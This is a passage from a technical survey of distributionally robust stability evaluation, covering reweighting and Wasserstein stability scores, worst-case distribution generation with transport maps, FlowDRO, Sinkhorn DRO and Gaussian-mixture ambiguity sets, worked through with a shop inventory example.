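The second form needs a search over only one number, $h$. The distribution that reaches the threshold gives each data point a weight proportional to $e^{h\ell}$, the same exponential weights as before. For the shop's limit of 30, $h$ is about 0.013 and the stability is 0.040. The busiest day's weight then rises from 20 to 31 per cent.

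It's hard to say whether 0.040 is large, but a classical result gives one way to interpret it. If each future day is drawn independently from the same five recorded days, the probability that the average cost over $m$ days reaches 30 falls roughly like $e^{-0.040m}$. This covers only bad luck while the customers stay the same, not the chance that they change.

A high threshold also makes the stability harder to estimate, because the estimate then depends on the largest losses, and the data contain few of them. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this. For losses that follow a gamma distribution, a common model for skewed positive quantities, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of data points as long as the threshold is below about twice the average loss. At four times the average, the error shrinks only with the fourth root, so halving the error takes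 16 times as much data.

Some evidence suggests that the reweighting measure identifies reliable models. Namkoong and colleagues considered an analyst in 2015 who has to predict which people use healthcare. Gradient-boosted trees and a random forest performed almost equally well on new data from 2015, but their performance diverged sharply in later years. In this problem and in one about queues, the designs with the highest stability also still performed well under the real and simulated shifts they tested.

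Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *The s-value*, apply the same idea to statistical conclusions. They look for the smallest shift, again measured by relative entropy, that would change the sign of an estimate, for example from a helpful treatment effect to a harmful one.

### A price for moving and a price for reweighting

Real data can change in both ways at once, as when a hospital sees more elderly patients and also buys a less accurate thermometer. Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, handle this by attaching a weight to every data point and letting the adversary alter both the point and its weight. Each recorded point $z_i$ starts with weight 1. Moving it to $z$ and changing its weight to $w$ costs

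$$\theta_1\, w\, d(z, z_i) + \theta_2\,(w \log w - w + 1),$$

where $d$ is the distance moved, often squared. The weights must still average 1. The parameter $\theta_1$ sets the price of moving and $\theta_2$ the price of reweighting. Moving a point of weight 2 costs twice as much as moving a point of weight 1, because twice as much probability has to travel. If $\theta_1$ is infinite, only reweighting remains and the average cost is $\theta_2$ times the relative entropy. If $\theta_2$ is infinite, the adversary can only move points, as in a Wasserstein test.

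The 2023 paper uses this cost function with the usual fixed radius and illustrates it with a support vector machine, a classifier that here separates two classes with a straight line. The classifier is trained on 32 random points in the plane. Both coefficients in the cost function are 1, and no point may change its class. As the radius grows from 0 through 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.5, more of the moved points end up misclassified. The adversary gives the most weight to those farthest on the wrong side of the line, which makes these errors more common.

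Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, turn this cost into a stability measure. If each point goes to a single destination $z_i'$ with weight $w_i$, the measure is

$$R(r) = \min_{z',\,w}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \Big[\theta_1 w_i\, d(z_i', z_i) + \theta_2\,(w_i \log w_i - w_i + 1)\Big]$$

subject to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,\ell(z_i') \ge r, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N w_i = 1.$$

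A higher score means that it takes a larger change in the data to make the model fail. The distribution that reaches the threshold with the smallest change is the "most sensitive distribution", and it serves as the worst-case distribution. The paper also gives a version that uses $(w-1)^2$ to measure reweighting.

As with the Wasserstein test, duality reduces the problem to a search for one number:

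$$R(r) = \max_{h \ge 0}\Big\{ h r - \theta_2 \log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell_h/\theta_2}\big] \Big\}, \qquad \ell_h(z_i) = \max_z\,\big[h\,\ell(z) - \theta_1 d(z, z_i)\big].$$

One can read $h$ as the adversary's reward per unit of loss. The adversary moves each point to where the reward minus the penalty for moving it is largest, then weights the points in proportion to $e^{\ell_h(z_i)/\theta_2}$, so points with a larger net reward get more weight. The right $h$ makes the average loss just reach $r$.

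The table shows the result for the shop's order of 100 and a limit of 30. Demand is measured in tens of units, movement is squared, and $1/\theta_1 + 1/\theta_2 = 1$.

| Prices | Rise in demand on days with 100 or more | Share of the busiest day | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving only ($\theta_1 = 1$) | 3.1 units | 20% | 0.062 |
| Both ($\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 2$) | 1.2 units | 26% | 0.048 |
| Reweighting only ($\theta_2 = 1$) | none | 31% | 0.040 |

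The mixed scenario reweights the data less than reweighting alone does, and moves points less than moving alone does. Blanchet and colleagues found the same pattern in a small example with 200 points in two classes, where a logistic regression had an average loss of 0.1 and the threshold was 0.5. Reweighting alone concentrated weight on a few points near the boundary between the classes, and moving alone shifted many points a long way. When both changes were allowed and penalized equally, the points moved moderately and no small group dominated. The researchers consider this scenario more reasonable, and it does look more natural, but that doesn't make it more likely to happen.

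### How hard the search is

For a linear classifier with a piecewise linear loss, such as the support vector machine, Blanchet and colleagues rewrite the whole problem as a finite convex program, which standard software solves exactly.

The rule for moving points is also simple when failure is measured by the error rate, provided one can find each point's distance to the nearest place where the model misclassifies it. Moving a point part of the way there does not raise the error rate, so the adversary either moves it just far enough or leaves it where it is. In the small example, where the original error rate was 1 per cent and the threshold was 30 per cent, all the moved points lay close to the boundary.

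For a neural network, the reward can have many peaks as the search looks for the best destination. Blanchet and colleagues take repeated small steps in the direction that raises the reward fastest, as in ordinary adversarial attacks, and then adjust $h$. The method converges to the right score if it solves the inner search almost perfectly. If the search misses harmful destinations, $\ell_h$ comes out too low and the score too high, so a weak attack makes a network look more stable than it is.

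### Three networks trained in different ways

The main comparison uses census data on working Californians. The task is to use 76 features to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000, with 2,000 people for training and 2,000 for evaluation. Blanchet and colleagues trained a small neural network with 16 hidden units in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training on moved data points, and tilted training, which gives extra influence to people with high losses.

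Adversarial training and tilted training both gave clearly higher stability than ordinary training. Adversarial training was the more stable of the two when moving data points was lightly penalized, and tilted training was when reweighting them was. The same reversal appeared in two other data sets, one on public health insurance among low-income Californians and one on deaths among 6,882 COVID-19 patients in Brazil. The scores also varied more from sample to sample when only reweighting was allowed, which fits the statistical difficulty that Namkoong and colleagues describe.

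The reversal follows almost directly from what each method minimises. Adversarial training minimises the loss after points have been moved, and it measures that movement by the same squared distance as the test. Tilted training minimises an average of exponential losses, which is the quantity inside the logarithm when the test only reweights points. So each method did best on the kind of change it was trained to resist. This is a good check that the measure works as intended, but it isn't evidence that the measure can predict which network will perform well after a real shift. The comparison didn't include data from a later year or another state.

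The failure threshold, a cross-entropy of 3.0, was also extreme. It corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 per cent for the correct answer, whereas a model that gave every person a 50 per cent chance of a high income would score 0.69. The test therefore measures how much the data must change to make the network confidently wrong about most people, and a user would have withdrawn the network long before that.

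### Sensitive features

Blanchet and colleagues can also test one feature at a time by putting an infinite penalty on changes to any other. A low score then means that the model fails after a small change in that feature. They ranked the features by this score for a logistic regression and a neural network on each data set, counting an error rate of 40 per cent as failure.

| Task | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, neural network | Finding |
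|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 83% | 82% | Both models sensitive to the "American Indian" category |
| Public insurance | 67% | 71% | Both sensitive to the same category |
| COVID-19 deaths | 70% | 69% | Both sensitive to age |

In the income data, the feature ranking prompted a comparison of racial groups. The neural network's accuracy was 82 per cent overall but 72 per cent for the racial group with the lowest accuracy. Adversarial training that changed only the "American Indian" feature raised the worst group's accuracy more than adversarial training on all racial features, and the same was true for public insurance. The ranking therefore led to a useful change in training, which supports the method more strongly than the ranking alone.

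Still, the models may not discriminate in the way the ranking suggests. The census data record race as a set of yes-or-no columns, and the search can change one column to a fraction such as 0.3 without changing the columns for other races, which produces a record that no person has. American Indians are also a small share of Californians, so the model learns the effect of that column from few people and may overestimate it by chance. The accuracy comparison concerns whichever group did worst, so it does not directly connect that group's errors to the sensitive feature.

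In the COVID-19 example, the two most sensitive features of the logistic regression were being 70 or older and being 40 or younger. Its accuracy was high for both age groups, but its macro F1 score, which weights deaths and survivals equally, was much lower. The model tended to predict death for the old and survival for the young whatever their symptoms, a shortcut that the high accuracy had hidden. When Blanchet and colleagues trained a separate model for each age group, the macro F1 score rose substantially for the youngest and the oldest.

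### When the ranking depends on the distance

A tester comparing two models needs a ranking that doesn't depend on arbitrary choices, but such a ranking doesn't always exist, even for two orders in the shop. An order of 125 leaves stock unsold on every recorded day and costs 25 on average, slightly more than the order of 100. The table shows the smallest change in the data that raises each order's average cost to 30.

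| Permitted change | Order of 100 | Order of 125 | More stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, ordinary Wasserstein distance | 2.0 | 1.7 | 100 |
| The same, with demand capped at 150 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 125 |
| Moving, type-2 Wasserstein distance | 2.5 | 5.0 | 125 |
| Reweighting, relative entropy | 0.040 | 0.063 | 125 |

The order of 125 looks fragile in the first row only because the ordinary distance allows rare, extreme days, such as a demand of 2,120 on one day in about 1,200. Under the type-2 distance, the smallest change that makes this order fail is a fall in demand of 5 units every day, and the order looks twice as stable as the order of 100.

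The score also depends on the units of measurement. With both prices at 2, the order of 100 had a score of 0.048 when the shop counted demand in tens. If the shop counts single units instead, the squared distances become 100 times as large, so moving the demand values barely helps the adversary, and the score rises to 0.080 even though the order and the demand are the same. In a model with many features, changing the units can also change which feature looks most sensitive. Relative entropy doesn't depend on the units, but it can't represent the errors of a faulty thermometer.

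A fair comparison of two models therefore requires the same data, units, distance, penalties and threshold for both. The resulting ranking is convincing only if it holds under reasonable changes to these choices. Blanchet and colleagues vary the penalties $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ while keeping $1/\theta_1 + 1/\theta_2$ fixed at 5. This makes the settings easier to compare but doesn't show which one resembles the shifts a model will encounter.

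Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, partly solve the problem of units. They choose a new average for a feature, find the closest data set with that average, and record how the model's predictions change. They move each feature's average between that feature's 5th and 95th percentiles, so full-scale changes in age and working hours are comparable. In census data on 48,842 people, the share predicted to have a high income rose with education and with average age up to about 50. However, when only the average age is specified, the closest data set unrealistically adds the same number of years to everyone and leaves education and marital status unchanged.

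The distance measure can also be learned from past shifts in the data. Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, use observed movements of data points to shorten distances in the directions that real changes take. They report that this reconstructs shifts more reliably in synthetic and real data. A stability score built on such a distance would treat familiar changes as small, but it would need examples of earlier shifts and might overstate the distance to an unprecedented one.

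The choice of distance will matter for language models too. *Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, extends the smallest-change measure to these models, focusing mainly on changes in language style and specialist subject matter. The distance between two questions has no obvious units, so a tester has even more freedom in setting it than with ages or incomes.

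### What a high score guarantees

If the calculation is exact, no permitted change smaller than the score can raise the average loss on the test data to the threshold. For the shop, the cost stays below 30 as long as the average movement in demand is less than 2 units. Larger changes can cause failure, but not all of them do. For example, a fall of 10 units on every day is five times as large, yet it lowers the cost to 18.

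*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization (2024)* describes stability measures as more intuitive than worst-case losses because the tester needn't fix the size of the ambiguity set. The tester still has to interpret the output, which is a distance. One way is to compare it with past changes. If the shop's demand usually moves by 6 units from one season to the next, a distance of 2 is worrying. Sampling noise complicates the comparison, since two finite samples from the same distribution also lie some distance apart.

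A very high score can mean that the test excludes the relevant change. An order of 110 never cost more than 30 on any recorded day, so no reweighting of those days can push its average cost past a limit of 31. Its score under reweighting is infinite, but it would fail if the recorded values moved by an average of 4.3 units.

The score also assumes that the correct answer stays the same when a data point moves. Blanchet and colleagues enforce this by giving any change of label an infinite penalty. The assumption is reasonable for a measurement error, because a faulty thermometer doesn't affect whether the patient survives. It is less reasonable when the person's circumstances really change. With several more years of education, someone might earn more than \$50,000, and the test would then count a correct prediction as a mistake. Monteiro and Loubes avoid this problem by not calculating an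 error rate for their altered data, which have no true labels. Their method can therefore show that predictions change with education, but not whether they should change.

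## Image classifiers tested with a continuous worst-case distribution

A classifier in use constantly receives new images, so its testers may want an unlimited supply of difficult ones. A discrete worst-case distribution is a fixed list of points, so it can't provide this. In *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead look for a continuous worst-case distribution, and train a neural network that turns any image into a harder version of itself. They build on FlowDRO, a method from *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023).

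### Why the nominal distribution needs a density

Both methods describe the worst case with a *transport map*, a function $T$ that sends each nominal data point to its place in the worst-case distribution. A function gives each point only one destination, so it can't represent a worst case that splits a point's probability. For example, when the shop wanted to know how often demand could reach 130, the adversary moved half the probability of the day with demand 110 and left the other half in place.

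The difficulty disappears if the nominal distribution $P$ has a density. No single demand then carries any probability of its own, so the adversary can move a demand of 110.1 and leave 109.9 alone. Brenier's theorem makes this precise for the type-2 Wasserstein distance, which averages squared movements. As Xie and Cheng (2025) explain in *Flow-based generative models as iterative algorithms in probability space*, if $P$ has a density, the cheapest way to turn it into another distribution $Q$ is always a map, and there is only one such map. Therefore

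$$W_2(P,Q)^2 = \min_{T:\; T(x)\,\sim\, Q}\; \mathbb{E}_P\,|T(x) - x|^2.$$

Both methods also replace the fixed radius with a penalty on distance, so that the adversary maximises the average loss minus $W_2(P,Q)^2/(2\gamma)$. A larger $\gamma$ makes movement cheaper and the scenario harsher. By Brenier's theorem, the adversary can search over maps instead of distributions:

$$\max_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\ell(T(x)) - \frac{1}{2\gamma}\,|T(x)-x|^2\Big].$$

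Xu and colleagues prove that searching over maps gives the same maximum as searching over distributions. For each distribution $Q$, the best map has a penalty exactly equal to the squared distance. Maps that move the data farther than necessary to produce $Q$ have a larger penalty, so including them in the search can't raise the maximum.

The expression in brackets involves only one $x$ at a time, so the adversary can choose the best destination for each point separately, as in the dual problem for the portfolio.

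### The map for the shop

For the shop's order of 100 and $\gamma = 2$, the adversary has two options for a demand of $x$. It can lower demand, which adds 1 to the cost for each unsold unit. The penalty for moving $d$ units is $d^2/4$, so it stops after 2 units, where another unit would add as much to the penalty as to the cost. Or it can raise demand, which adds 3 for each missing unit and is worth continuing for 6 units. After the penalty, the two options are worth

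$$101 - x \;\;\text{(down by 2)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3x - 291 \;\;\text{(up by 6)}.$$

They are equal at $x = 98$, so the map lowers every demand below 98 by 2 and raises every demand above 98 by 6.

| Nominal demand | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New demand | 78 | 88 | 106 | 116 | 126 |
| Cost before | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Cost after | 22 | 12 | 18 | 48 | 78 |

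The average cost rises from 24 to 35.6. The type-2 distance is 4.8, which the tester learns only after solving the problem. To get a radius of 4, she would have to lower $\gamma$ to about 1.66, which gives the same scenario as the type-2 test of the shop described earlier.

The five recorded days thus become five new points, as they would in a discrete test. The worst case is continuous only if the nominal distribution is. Suppose the shop fits a normal curve with the observed mean of 100 and variance of 200. The same map then applies to every possible demand. For example, it moves a demand of 95, which the shop has never recorded, to 93. The average cost under the fitted curve rises from 22.6 to 33.2.

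A worst-case distribution can look unnatural even when it has a density. In this continuous scenario, no demand ends up between 96 and 104, although the order is 100 and the fitted curve makes demands near 100 the most likely.

### Moving the points step by step

An image classifier has no simple formula for the best destination. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the data points as particles and move them gradually. Each particle $v_i$ starts at its data point $x_i$ and takes repeated steps of

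$$v_i \;\leftarrow\; v_i + \eta\Big(\nabla_v\,\ell(\theta, v_i) - \frac{1}{\gamma}(v_i - x_i)\Big).$$

The first term in the brackets pushes the particle in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The second pulls it back towards its data point, more strongly the farther it has gone. The step size $\eta$ sets how far it moves each time. With $\eta = 0.4$, the particle for the shop's day with demand 120 moves to 121.2, then 122.2, then 122.9, and eventually settles at 126, where the two terms balance.

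After each step of the particles, the method also adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to lower the average loss on a batch of $m$ moved points:

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \tau\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta, v_i).$$

Cheng and colleagues call this scheme gradient descent ascent because the classifier's updates lower the loss while the particles' updates raise it. The older approach searches completely for the particles' best destinations before each adjustment of the classifier. Taking one step of each saves computation that would go into finding destinations that are soon outdated, since the classifier will change again.

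A particle can settle in the wrong place. In the shop, a demand of 99 should rise to 105, where the cost is 15. But at 99, lowering demand raises the cost, so a particle that starts there moves down to 97, where the cost is 3, and stays there. After the penalty, 97 is worth 2 to the adversary and 105 is worth 6. A particle that starts at exactly 100 has no defined slope to follow and needs a push in the right direction.

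### A network that imitates the particles

The particles give new positions only for the data points in the search. To handle other points, Cheng and colleagues train a second neural network, $T_\varphi$, which takes a data point and predicts where its particle has gone. The training minimises the average squared error

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\,|T_\varphi(x_i) - v_i|^2,$$

which they call the matching loss. The network doesn't wait for the particles to settle. It learns from their current positions after each step, so both finish at about the same time. For a new image, it then gives the destination in a single calculation without any search.

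A smooth network, however, can't reproduce the jump in the shop's exact map from 96 to 104 at a demand of 98. A continuous function has to pass through every value in between, so it must map some demand near 98 to exactly 100, where the order is perfect and the cost is zero.

The error can spread much further when data are scarce. Suppose a network learned only the five moved days and drew a straight line between neighbouring ones. It would move a demand of 95 up to 97 instead of down to 93. The shop would then lose 3, less than the 5 it would lose without an adversary. A network can thus match its training particles perfectly and still make new points easier.

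If the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is small enough, the exact map has no jumps. The shop's cost has a sharp corner at 100, so its gap, which is $4\gamma$ wide, shrinks with $\gamma$ but never closes completely. When $\gamma$ is large, a point can have two equally good destinations far apart even if the loss is smooth, and the map may jump there.

### Three experiments

The first experiment fits a simple regression model to a bell-shaped function of position, using 200 random points in a square. The particles move towards positions where the model does badly. Gradient descent ascent and the older method started from the same values and reached the same solution. With $\gamma = 0.5$, gradient descent ascent needed 751 gradient evaluations for the particles, about 30 per cent fewer than the older method's 1,078. The older method's inner searches took up to eight evaluations at the start but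 only about one near the end, because each search began where the last had finished. Gradient descent ascent also needed fewer evaluations with $\gamma = 1$.

The other two experiments use standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories). Pixel distance is a poor guide to how similar two images look, so Cheng and colleagues first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and can turn a code back into an image. The particles move among these codes, and the penalty uses the distance between them.

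| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Images used to train the autoencoder | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Numbers in each code | 32 | 256 |
| Images in the search for the worst case | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Batches of training | 20,000 | 20,000 |

In both, the forces on the particles, the gradient of the classifier's loss and the matching loss shrank steadily. Cheng and colleagues then applied the trained network to unseen test images. Between the original code and the new one, the images changed gradually, and digits took on the shape of other digits. The changes to a test digit also resembled those to the most similar training digit, which suggests that the network had learned a general rule.

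These results show that the calculation works on images, but they are much weaker evidence about how well it tests a classifier. Cheng and colleagues measure the calculation's convergence and judge the new images by eye. They report neither the classifier's accuracy on the generated images nor a comparison with other ways of making hard images. The digits they show are the test images that changed most in each of five classes, so typical ones may look quite different.

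The classifier is also unusual because it is a small network that takes latent codes as input, whereas deployed classifiers normally take pixels. A tester could attach the decoder to a pixel classifier and search in the same way, but the search would still cover only images that the decoder can produce. This limit excludes most meaningless noise, but it may also exclude real problems such as an unusual camera fault.

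### A fixed classifier under attack

FlowDRO provides the measurements that are missing here and leaves the classifier unchanged. It also represents the map differently, as a flow that moves each point along a smooth path. A neural network gives the direction and speed at every position. Xu and colleagues train several such networks, or blocks, in sequence, each starting from the previous block's output.

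The computation grows in proportion to the number of images. With three blocks of three stages each, as in one of the paper's illustrations, moving an image takes 36 evaluations of the flow networks.

A flow can also produce hard images without starting from an existing one. A second generative model turns random noise into an ordinary image, and the flow then makes that image harder to classify. The second model limits the result, since any kind of image it fails to produce will also be missing from the worst case.

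In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues attacked VGG-16, a standard image classifier that they had trained on CIFAR-10. They compared FlowDRO with two versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), a common pointwise attack. One version limits the total change to an image, and the other limits the change to any single pixel value. All three attacks made the same average squared change to the test images.

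| | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| PGD, limit on the total change | 61.4% | 6.2 |
| PGD, limit on each pixel | 41.6% | 10.5 |
| FlowDRO | 24.2% | 32.3 |

FlowDRO should have some advantage because it can move some images farther than others. Xu and colleagues prove that the worst distribution within a given distance does at least as much damage as a pointwise attack that may move every image by that distance.

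But the pointwise attacks may not have found the most damaging changes. An attack with a limit on the total change can make the same changes as the other version, provided they are equally large overall. If both had found the most damaging changes, the version with the total limit should have done at least about as much damage, but it did far less. FlowDRO was clearly more effective than these particular attacks, though a stronger pointwise attack might narrow the gap.

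FlowDRO's flow also works in an autoencoder's latent space. Compression and reconstruction alone can blur an image enough to lower accuracy, so a tester who uses either method should also run the classifier on images reconstructed without any shift in latent space.

### Spreading each point into a curve

A third approach, *Sinkhorn DRO*, produces a continuous worst case directly from a finite data set. It uses a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance that penalises the adversary for concentrating probability too much. According to *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), the worst-case distribution has a density relative to a reference distribution the tester picks in advance, such as a uniform distribution over demands.

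*A Data-Driven Approach to Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets* (2022) gives the formula. Each data point $x$ spreads into a density proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\ell(z) - \lambda\, c(x,z)}{\kappa}\Big),$$

where $c(x,z)$ is the cost of moving from $x$ to $z$, $\lambda$ is the price of movement and $\kappa$ sets the amount of smoothing. The adversary still prefers destinations with a high loss and a short journey, but it no longer puts everything on the best one.

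In the shop example, using squared distances with $\lambda = 1/4$ and $\kappa = 2$ matches the case $\gamma = 2$. The day with demand 120 becomes a bell curve centred on 126 with a standard deviation of 2. A demand of 98 becomes a curve with two equal peaks, at 96 and 104, and the density at 100 is 14 per cent of its value at the peaks. Sinkhorn DRO can therefore split a point between two bad destinations, whereas a smooth network must send it to a single place, which may be harmless.

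The smoothing comes from a reference distribution that the tester chooses, not from the data. *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) gives an example in which the ordinary Wasserstein worst case has only two points, while the Sinkhorn versions cover the whole plane. As the smoothing increases, the worst case moves towards the reference distribution, so a heavily smoothed test mostly reflects the tester's choice of reference.

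Sampling is also difficult. *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) defines a separate worst-case distribution for each observation and approaches it over many iterations. This is manageable for a newsvendor problem but harder for images, and Xu and colleagues consider Sinkhorn DRO better suited to data with few dimensions.

### Moving whole groups of data

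The adversary can also work with groups of data points. A *Gaussian mixture* describes data as a blend of several normal curves, each with a weight, a mean and a spread. A shop might use one curve for ordinary days and another for Saturdays. *Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization using a Continuous Parameter Space Wasserstein-2 Ambiguity Set* (Dey and Mehrotra, 2026) builds its ambiguity set from such mixtures.

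For one variable, the squared type-2 distance between two normal curves with means $m, m'$ and standard deviations $s, s'$ is

$$(m - m')^2 + (s - s')^2.$$

This amount, weighted by probability, counts against the adversary when it turns one curve into another. In the older version of the method, the adversary can only shift weight among a fixed list of curves, so it can make Saturdays more common but not busier. Dey and Mehrotra let it choose new means and spreads within set limits, so the Saturdays themselves can change. This is the same as the difference between reweighting data points and moving them.

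They tested both versions on the energy schedule for an electric-vehicle charging station. The schedule had to meet a requirement with a target probability, and they checked how often it did so on real data held back from the calculation. The ranges below give these results, in per cent, across several radii.

| Target | Weights only | Means may move by 5% | Means may move by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
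| 95 | 92.8–94.9 | 95.0–96.4 | 95.9–97.7 |
| 97 | 94.1–95.3 | 96.2–97.4 | 96.8–98.5 |
| 99 | 95.6–96.0 | 97.5–98.5 | 98.1–99.2 |

Changing only the weights never reached the target, even with a radius a thousand times larger than in the main settings. Allowing the curves to move raised the cost of the schedule by about 1.5 to 5 per cent and took 4.6 to 24 hours of computing. Only the wider limit on the means reached the 99 per cent target, and only at the largest of the three radii.

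This is a study of robust decisions, so it doesn't show whether the worst-case mixtures resemble real days at the station. But the mixtures are practical as scenarios, because a person can read a few means and spreads more easily than thousands of moved points and can still draw as many samples as needed.

The nominal distribution also needs enough normal curves to fit the clusters in the data. Dey and Mehrotra fitted a single normal curve to artificial data with three clusters. That curve was 2.23 units from the fitted three-cluster distribution, so an ambiguity set around it would need a radius of at least 2.23 to include the pattern already in the data.

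### Discrete and continuous worst cases compared

Cheng and colleagues criticise discrete worst-case distributions as "supported only on the training data". This is true of some methods but not of discrete worst cases in general. In the shop example, the adversary can move a day to a demand of 126, which does not appear in the shop's record. FlowDRO's equations also allow such moves, since Xu and colleagues show that with a finite data set their problem becomes a search for one freely chosen destination per point. In the same passage, Cheng and colleagues more accurately describe the resulting samples as perturbations of training points.

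The stronger criticism applies to a hypothesis-testing method that Xu and colleagues use for comparison. As they describe it, the method moves probability among the recorded points, so it can replace one recorded image with another but can't alter an image. With 200 and with 500 training images, FlowDRO did more damage to a classifier of zeros and eights than this method did, at the same or a smaller distance. If both methods had the same nominal images and distance, no map could do more damage than the exact worst-case distribution. The result is therefore evidence against moving probability only among recorded images, not against discrete worst cases whose points are free to move.

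The same distinction affects how much computation is needed. The linear program that Xu and colleagues describe has roughly one variable for every pair of data points, or 25 million for 5,000 images. The convex program for the portfolio grows only in proportion to the number of data points. So does the work of running a separate search for each point, which can also handle new points. Once $\gamma$ and the classifier are fixed, a new image needs only one more search, not the retraining that Cheng and colleagues say pointwise methods require for each new input. The trained network avoids that search, which is worthwhile for a million images but hardly necessary for a hundred.

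| | Discrete Wasserstein | Transport network | Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the worst case | A list of moved data points, at most one of them split | One destination for every possible nominal point | A density spread around each data point |
| New samples | None beyond the list, unless the tester repeats the search | Unlimited, given new nominal data | Unlimited |
| Accuracy | Exact for some losses, such as the shop's | Approximate, with blurred jumps | Exact formula, approximate sampling |
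| Main cost | One optimisation problem or a search for each point | Training the network | Sampling around each point |
| What the tester must add | A distance and a radius | A distance, $\gamma$ and a network | A distance, a radius, the smoothing and a reference distribution |

Whether the worst case can be computed exactly depends more on the loss function than on whether the worst-case distribution is discrete. A neural network's loss isn't the maximum of a few concave functions, so a discrete test, like a continuous one, has to rely on gradient steps and can stop at the wrong point for the same reasons.

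The exact worst-case loss at a given distance is an upper limit on the average loss. Apart from sampling error, the average loss on generated images is only a lower limit on that worst case. A high loss on these images can therefore reveal a weakness, but a low loss may only mean that the search was poor.

A discrete worst case is therefore better when the loss has a suitable form or when people want to inspect a short list of scenarios. A transport network is more useful when images arrive in a large, steady flow or when someone needs many adverse examples to estimate a rate.

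### What the guarantees cover

Cheng and colleagues prove that gradient descent ascent reaches a nearly *stationary point*, where the gradients are so small that minor adjustments to the classifier or the particles have almost no effect. Halving the permitted gradient can require four times as many steps. The result covers both small and large values of $\gamma$, so it improves on methods that need each particle's search to have a single peak.

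A stationary point isn't necessarily the worst case. For a demand of 99, for example, the shop's particle at 97 is stationary but isn't at the worst case. One of the theorems rules this out by assuming that each data point has a single best destination and that the slope is steep wherever a particle is far below its maximum, so a particle can't stop at a lower peak. Cheng and colleagues call the assumption somewhat strong, and the shop's cost violates it because a demand of 98 has two equally good destinations. With a neural network, the assumption is hard to check for every image.

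The theory also assumes full knowledge of the nominal distribution. Cheng and colleagues leave the error from a finite sample to later work. This error could be large in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where 2,000 images represent a 256-dimensional space. The theorems don't cover the imitating network either, so a small matching loss on the training images doesn't guarantee a small loss on new ones.

A tester can partly check how well the network finds worst-case images by taking a few hundred new images and measuring the classifier's loss on the altered version the network produces for each. She then searches from several starting points for an altered version of each image with a higher loss. If the searches find much higher losses at a similar distance from the original images, the network is too weak for the test.

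### Testing the model that is in use

In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues train the classifier while the particles move. This makes sense for training a robust classifier but not for testing an existing one, because the final scenario is fitted to a different model from the one in use.

In the shop example, a manager who tested the old order with the new order's worst-case scenario would underestimate the danger. With $\gamma = 2$, joint training would raise the order from 100 to 112. Against the new order, the adversary lowers the recorded demands of 80, 90 and 100 by 2 and raises 120 by 6. It gains equally from moving 110 down to 108 or up to 116. Under the harsher of these two scenarios, the order of 100 costs 32.4 on average, compared with 35.6 under its own worst case at the same $\gamma$. The new order's scenario is milder mainly because demand on the day with 100 falls to 98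 instead of rising to 106.

The digits that Cheng and colleagues display are a similar mixture. The network learned to make them while the classifier was changing, but the predicted labels beside them come from the original classifier. Some of these labels are wrong, so the images transfer to the original classifier to some extent, but they may not be the images on which it does worst.

The tester can fix this by leaving out the update of $\theta$ and moving only the particles, as FlowDRO does with its pretrained classifiers. She also has to retrain the transport network whenever the classifier changes.

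Cheng and colleagues also study a version in which the classifier adapts fully to each distribution before the adversary chooses one. The resulting shift remains difficult after retraining, so it could help someone identify where retraining would not be enough. However, this version also doesn't test how the present classifier would fail.

### When a changed image needs a new label

A generated image counts as an error if the classifier's prediction differs from the label of the original image. This is fair only if that label still fits the generated image. If the map adds a stroke to a zero until it looks like an eight, a classifier that predicts "eight" is right, but the test counts an error.

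Xu and colleagues keep the labels fixed while the images change, as is usual in attacks of this kind. One of their examples turns a zero into an eight, but it comes from a privacy application, where the aim is to hide the original digit. In a stress test, the same change would make the classifier look worse than it is, because reading the new image as an eight would count as an error. Xu and colleagues also observe that FlowDRO tends to move digits near the edge of one group into another, because such moves are short and raise the loss a great deal.

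The objective encourages this, because a classifier that recognises eights well gives its highest losses to perfect eights labelled as zeros, so the adversary gains most by making them. As the classifier improves, wrong labels may make up more of the worst case. Both papers present "meaningful" changes as a strength of their images, but a meaningful change to a digit often turns it into a different digit. The CIFAR-10 images behind FlowDRO's accuracy of 24 per cent could likewise include some that no longer show the object in their label.

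No formula gives the right label for an image after it has been changed. The regression experiment avoids this problem because Cheng and colleagues know the right answer at every position and use the answer for the new position after a move. The shop also avoids it, because a demand of 126 has a definite cost whatever demand it came from.

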